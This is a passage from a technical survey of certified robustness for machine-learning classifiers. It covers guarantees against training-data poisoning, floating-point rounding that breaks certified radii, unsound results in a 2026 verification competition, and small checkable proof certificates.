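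Another approach, which works with any classifier, splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A flipped label affects only one part and can change at most one vote, so a lead of 400 votes is safe against at least 199 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues improve on this by calculating how many flips it takes to change each vote. With classifiers trained on squared error, ten parts of CIFAR-10 gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Splitting is poorly suited to graphs with few labels. To address this, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds estimated labels and artificial links to each part.

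### From very wide networks to ordinary ones

The certificates based on the neural tangent kernel come from experiments with SVMs, not with networks of finite width. The outputs of the SVM and a finite network differ by an amount of order (ln h)/√h, where h is the number of units in the narrowest layer. This is about 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million, leaving out a constant factor that could be large. A certificate carries over to a finite network only if the lowest score under attack exceeds the actual difference. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the certificate becomes incomplete if the network isn't wide enough. It could also be wrong, since a score just above zero in the SVM may be below zero in the network.

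Infinitely wide networks also learn differently from those in practical use. Their gradients stay as they were at the random start, so training only reweights existing features. Practical networks usually learn new features, which is a large part of their success, and they rarely use the hinge loss. Results for very wide networks are therefore useful for comparing designs, such as testing whether links in a graph protect against tampering, but they shouldn't count as certificates for a real trained network.

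### Bounding gradient training directly

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks the training of ordinary networks. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval of possible values for every weight. At each step, it bounds the gradient over all weights in the intervals and all permitted changes to the current batch, then widens the intervals to match. After training, the intervals contain every network that the attacker could have produced. If all of these networks give a test input the same label, the prediction is safe.

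The intervals can grow even when real training would shrink them. Suppose the loss for a weight w is ½w² and the learning rate is 0.1. A training step replaces w with w − 0.1w, which is 0.9w. If tampering has left w somewhere between −1 and 1, the true range after the step is −0.9 to 0.9. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of w as unrelated and gives −1.1 to 1.1. After 50 steps, the true range is about ±0.005 and the computed one is about ±117. The SVM certificates avoid this problem because the optimality conditions describe only the result of training.

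In experiments on household electricity use, the bounds became looser as the network got wider or deeper and as training went on. Useful guarantees often require larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual. On MNIST with flipped labels, the method never beat a vote among 3,000 separately trained networks, but it needs only one network and typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

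It did better when only the last layers were being trained. In one test, a network that detects abnormal retinal scans was trained further to recognise a new condition. The guaranteed accuracy was higher than the network's accuracy before this extra training as long as fewer than about 600 of the 6,000 labels in each batch could be wrong.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) makes the analysis of gradient training exact. It encodes every step of training, including the scores, gradients, weight updates and final test, in a single optimisation problem. The answer holds for one set of starting weights and one order of the examples. In principle the method covers ReLU networks, but all the experiments use a single linear layer, which for classification is a linear SVM.

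The training sets had between 80 and 320 examples. On one with 100 examples and nine features, the solver found the provably worst attack within an hour only when at most five labels were flipped. For six or more, it gave a valid bound that may be too pessimistic. Existing interval methods could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% on these small problems.

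## Proofs that failed: rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most of the certificates described so far are theorems about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits, so almost every operation rounds its result. If rounding makes a certified radius slightly too large, the certificate is false.

An example with three-digit arithmetic shows the effect. A linear SVM with the score x₁ + x₂ gives the input (1, 0) a score of 1, and the exact safe L2 distance for that input is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. A computer that keeps only three digits rounds √2 to 1.41 and gets a radius of 1/1.41 = 0.709. Subtracting 0.501 from both coordinates is a change of length 0.7085, which is inside the computed radius, but the new score is −0.002, so the class changes.

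### Attacks inside the certified radius

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) found such changes in ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. For a linear classifier, its attack starts with a change that points straight at the decision boundary and is exactly as long as the certified radius. The attack then shifts the coordinates of this change to neighbouring floating-point numbers, trying up to thousands of combinations, and looks for one that flips the label without exceeding the radius, which would be impossible if the certificate were correct.

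The attacker also has to calculate the length of the change, and the results depend heavily on the method used. A lenient test uses ordinary arithmetic, which can make a change look shorter than it is, while a strict test uses an upper limit on the true length.

| Classifier | Source of the certificate | Success, lenient test | Success, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | Division by ‖w‖₂ | About 50% | About 5% |
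| 45 linear SVMs, each for two MNIST digits | Division by ‖w‖₂ | Up to 23.2% | Up to 0.16% |
| ReLU network, 100 hidden units | Mixed-integer solver | 15.8% | Not tried |
| Same design, all units always on | Mixed-integer solver | 60.8% | Not tried |
| ReLU network, one hidden unit, always on | β-CROWN | 2.6% | Not tried |

The figure is 50% because rounding makes the computed radius too large about half the time. The attack succeeded at least once against 44 of the 45 SVMs under the lenient test, but against only 11 under the strict one. A rate of 0.16% is about three images in 2,000, so the strict test leaves most of the apparent violations unconfirmed.

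In one published example, the certified radius is about 333.6 for pixel values from 0 to 255, and a change shorter than this by one unit in the 13th decimal place flips the label. The practical danger is small, because an image file that stores whole brightness levels could not hold the altered image. But the certificate is still wrong, since it is supposed to cover every input within the radius.

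Exact certificates are easy to break because the true radius extends right up to the boundary, so an error in the last digit is enough to let in a wrongly labelled input. A conservative certificate stops short of the boundary, and the gap absorbs rounding errors as long as it is larger than they are. In the toy SVM with the kernel (x·y)², affine forms proved that the score stays above about 0.13, while the true minimum was about 0.89. That gap is trillions of times larger than a typical 64-bit rounding error. But nobody controls how large the gap is. Branch and bound stops splitting a problem as soon as the bound is good enough, so the remaining gap may be tiny.

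Jin and colleagues tested the network verifiers at the decision boundary, where there is the least room for rounding error. They moved each image in tiny steps until its label changed, then checked whether the verifier would certify the image at that distance, which a sound verifier never does. The solver's failure rate was highest for the network whose hidden units are all on for every image. Such a network is linear over the whole range of images, so its bounds can be as tight as a linear SVM's. They also tested β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, on a network of this kind, but it wrongly certified only 53 of 2,078 images. These rates are for tests at the boundary, and a false certificate is far less likely for an image whose nearest error is much further away than the radius being tested.

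The attack also succeeded against randomised smoothing on up to 21% of images, but rounding is probably not the main cause. The rate fell to 5% when each vote used 10,000 noisy copies of the image instead of 100, which suggests that many labels changed by chance in the vote.

### Rounding outwards

Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not a reliable remedy. Jin and colleagues give an example of a linear classifier whose computed radius is wrong by up to about 1,000. (The radius itself is around 10¹⁷, so the relative error is still minute.)

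How large a margin is safe depends on how many numbers are added, how large they are and the precision of the arithmetic. When a program adds up n products wᵢxᵢ one after another, the error is at most about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For the earlier linear SVM with 150,528 inputs and a score of 1.4, this limit is about 0.00000002 in 64 bits. In 32 bits it is 9.7, which is too large to prove that the score is positive, although the actual error would almost certainly be far smaller. Adding the products in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, reduces the 32-bit limit to about 0.001.

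Interval arithmetic with outward rounding keeps track of the error automatically by rounding each lower end down and each upper end up. In the three-digit example, √2 lies in [1.41, 1.42], so the radius lies in [0.704, 0.710], and the certificate uses 0.704. Jin and colleagues prove that this lower end is a valid radius whenever the original formula is valid for real numbers. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded, even under the lenient test. SAVer, Ranzato and Zanella's verifier, also rounds its limits on the score outward.

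A second problem is that the classifier also runs in floating-point arithmetic. An input just inside the safe distance has a tiny positive score, and rounding errors might make the computed score negative even when the radius is valid. Plain intervals can rule this out if the verifier carries out the same operations in the same order as the classifier, because its outward-rounded intervals then also contain every rounded result the classifier can produce. Affine forms don't automatically have this property, because they cancel terms that the classifier computes and rounds separately.

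Outward rounding slows a verifier, because each addition becomes two and each multiplication up to four. It also prevents the verifier from proving true properties whose margin is smaller than the accumulated error. The slowdown is tolerable for SAVer, which needed at most half a second per image. Outward rounding is harder to do on graphics processors, whose fast matrix routines normally round to the nearest number and may add terms in a different order from one machine to another. This may be why PyRAT's developers guarantee correct treatment of rounding only on ordinary processors. alabsystems' *ny*, a network verifier at an early stage of development, carries certified limits on rounding error through the arithmetic behind each answer.

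Another approach is to verify the program instead of the formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) assembled 912 problems about neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on them.

### Wrong answers in the competition

Programming errors can also make a verifier wrong. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The table shows these answers next to those that Ladner and colleagues credited.

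| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported | Proofs credited | Counterexamples credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 | 998 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 | 695 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 | 759 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 | 355 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 | 898 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 |

The first column combines invalid counterexamples and false proofs. Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer, had a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Invalid counterexamples are harmless to anyone who checks them, but a false proof is more dangerous because it looks just like a true one.

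SobolBox shows how easily a false proof could escape notice. It samples the input region, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it has found satisfies that property. Its developer describes these results as unsound, but the competition still credited it with 204 proofs because no other tool refuted them. So the five tools missing from the table are not necessarily sound. Two of them, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

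The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only when a small tolerance was allowed, so a true property could be judged false. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 0.5 would count as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would be correct under the rules.

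Now the input must lie exactly within the specified region. The organisers ignore the tool's reported output and compute it themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If this output breaks the rule without any allowance for error, the counterexample overturns any claimed proof. If it falls short of breaking the rule by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain, because ONNX Runtime also rounds its results.

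### Planted counterexamples

When no tool has been able to settle a case, it is hard to check a new claim to have proved it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2025) provides networks trained to contain counterexamples that attacks rarely find, so any claimed proof that these counterexamples don't exist must be false. Tests on these networks exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

The 2026 competition included 60 cases inspired by this work, as well as the SAT ReLU benchmark, whose answers are also known in advance. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth, so it seems that in 2026 a false proof was still penalized only if another tool found the planted counterexample.

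A verifier can also test itself. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within its computed bounds, but it still gave ten wrong or unsupported answers. Such checks can reveal faults, but passing them does not prove that a verifier is correct, just as passing a test set does not prove that a classifier is.

The same limitation applies to Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers wrote with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues do not describe how the developers checked the program. The competition provides some evidence that Vibecheck's proofs are correct, since no other tool refuted any of the 1,947. The totals also imply that α,β-CROWN proved at least about 89% of the same properties. But Vibecheck uses some of the same methods, so both tools could make the same mistake.

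### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a proof-producing verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it also writes out a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Bugs in the verifier then matter far less, and so does whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

For a ReLU network, the certificate can be a list of cases with a set of multipliers for each. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), and suppose the verifier has to show that p − q never reaches 0.6. If x is positive, then p = x and q is at least x − 0.5, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

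- p − q ≥ 0.6
- x − p ≥ 0
- q − x ≥ −0.5

Multiplying each line by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is false. If x is zero or negative, then p = 0 and q ≥ 0, and a similar sum gives 0 ≥ 0.6. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution. Finding the cases and multipliers may take hours, but the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

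*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes a checker based on this lemma for proofs produced by Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. An earlier checker for Marabou's proofs had no correctness guarantee. The new one is written in the proof assistant Imandra, which let the researchers prove it sound.

These certificates can be very large. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network to prove rule 1 for ACAS Xu, and a certificate would need multipliers for roughly as many cases. With a thousand inequalities in each case, it could contain 37 million numbers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks certificates by removing intermediate results the verifier recorded but the final proof does not need. The best version of the method shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average and checking times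 by 30% to 88%.

Many verifiers save time by analysing a simplified network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reports that proof-producing verifiers did not support this shortcut. It proposes a certificate in two parts, one proving the property for the simplified network and the other proving that the simplification is valid. Existing tools can produce the first part, and the paper offers a first, preliminary method for the second.

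*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings certificates into Lean, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof. Any outside tool may produce the bounds, but Lean accepts them only after checking them against its own definition of the network.

A verifier can also prove a true theorem about the wrong network. People usually train a network in the software library PyTorch, export it to a file and give the file to a verifier, but the exported version may differ from the original, for example in how it treats the edges of an image. TorchLean helps prevent this by using one definition of the network for training, running and verifying. It can interpret that definition with real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. The proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics processors. George and colleagues tested the system on selected problems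 in the competition's format. The competition does not yet require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call that a longer-term goal.

### How much code has to be right

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for the proof to be valid. For SAVer, it includes about 2,500 lines of C, the compiler and the processor. For Gaussian kernels, it also includes the exponential function, which C does not require to round in a particular direction. A careful reader could read SAVer's code in a few days. This would be worth doing because Ranzato and Zanella's hand-worked examples contain the kind of mistakes that would make a verifier unsound if they occurred in its code.

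α,β-CROWN depends on its own library for bound propagation, on PyTorch and the software that runs graphics processors, and for some benchmarks on Gurobi, whose code outsiders cannot inspect. Together these are far larger than SAVer.

The difference has more to do with what the verifiers were designed to do than with the classifiers. SAVer computes one set of bounds for one kind of formula, and an equally small program could pass intervals through a ReLU network. An SVM verifier that used branch and bound on a graphics processor would need much of the same software as α,β-CROWN. Checkable proofs could even reverse the comparison, because a network verifier could then be any size as long as the checker was small.

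A linear SVM needs the smallest trusted base. If s is the score, an L2 radius r is valid whenever

r²(w₁² + … + wₙ²) < s²

Every ordinary floating-point number is an exact fraction, so a few lines of code can compute s and check this inequality without rounding. This takes about 1,570 multiplications for an image of 784 pixels.
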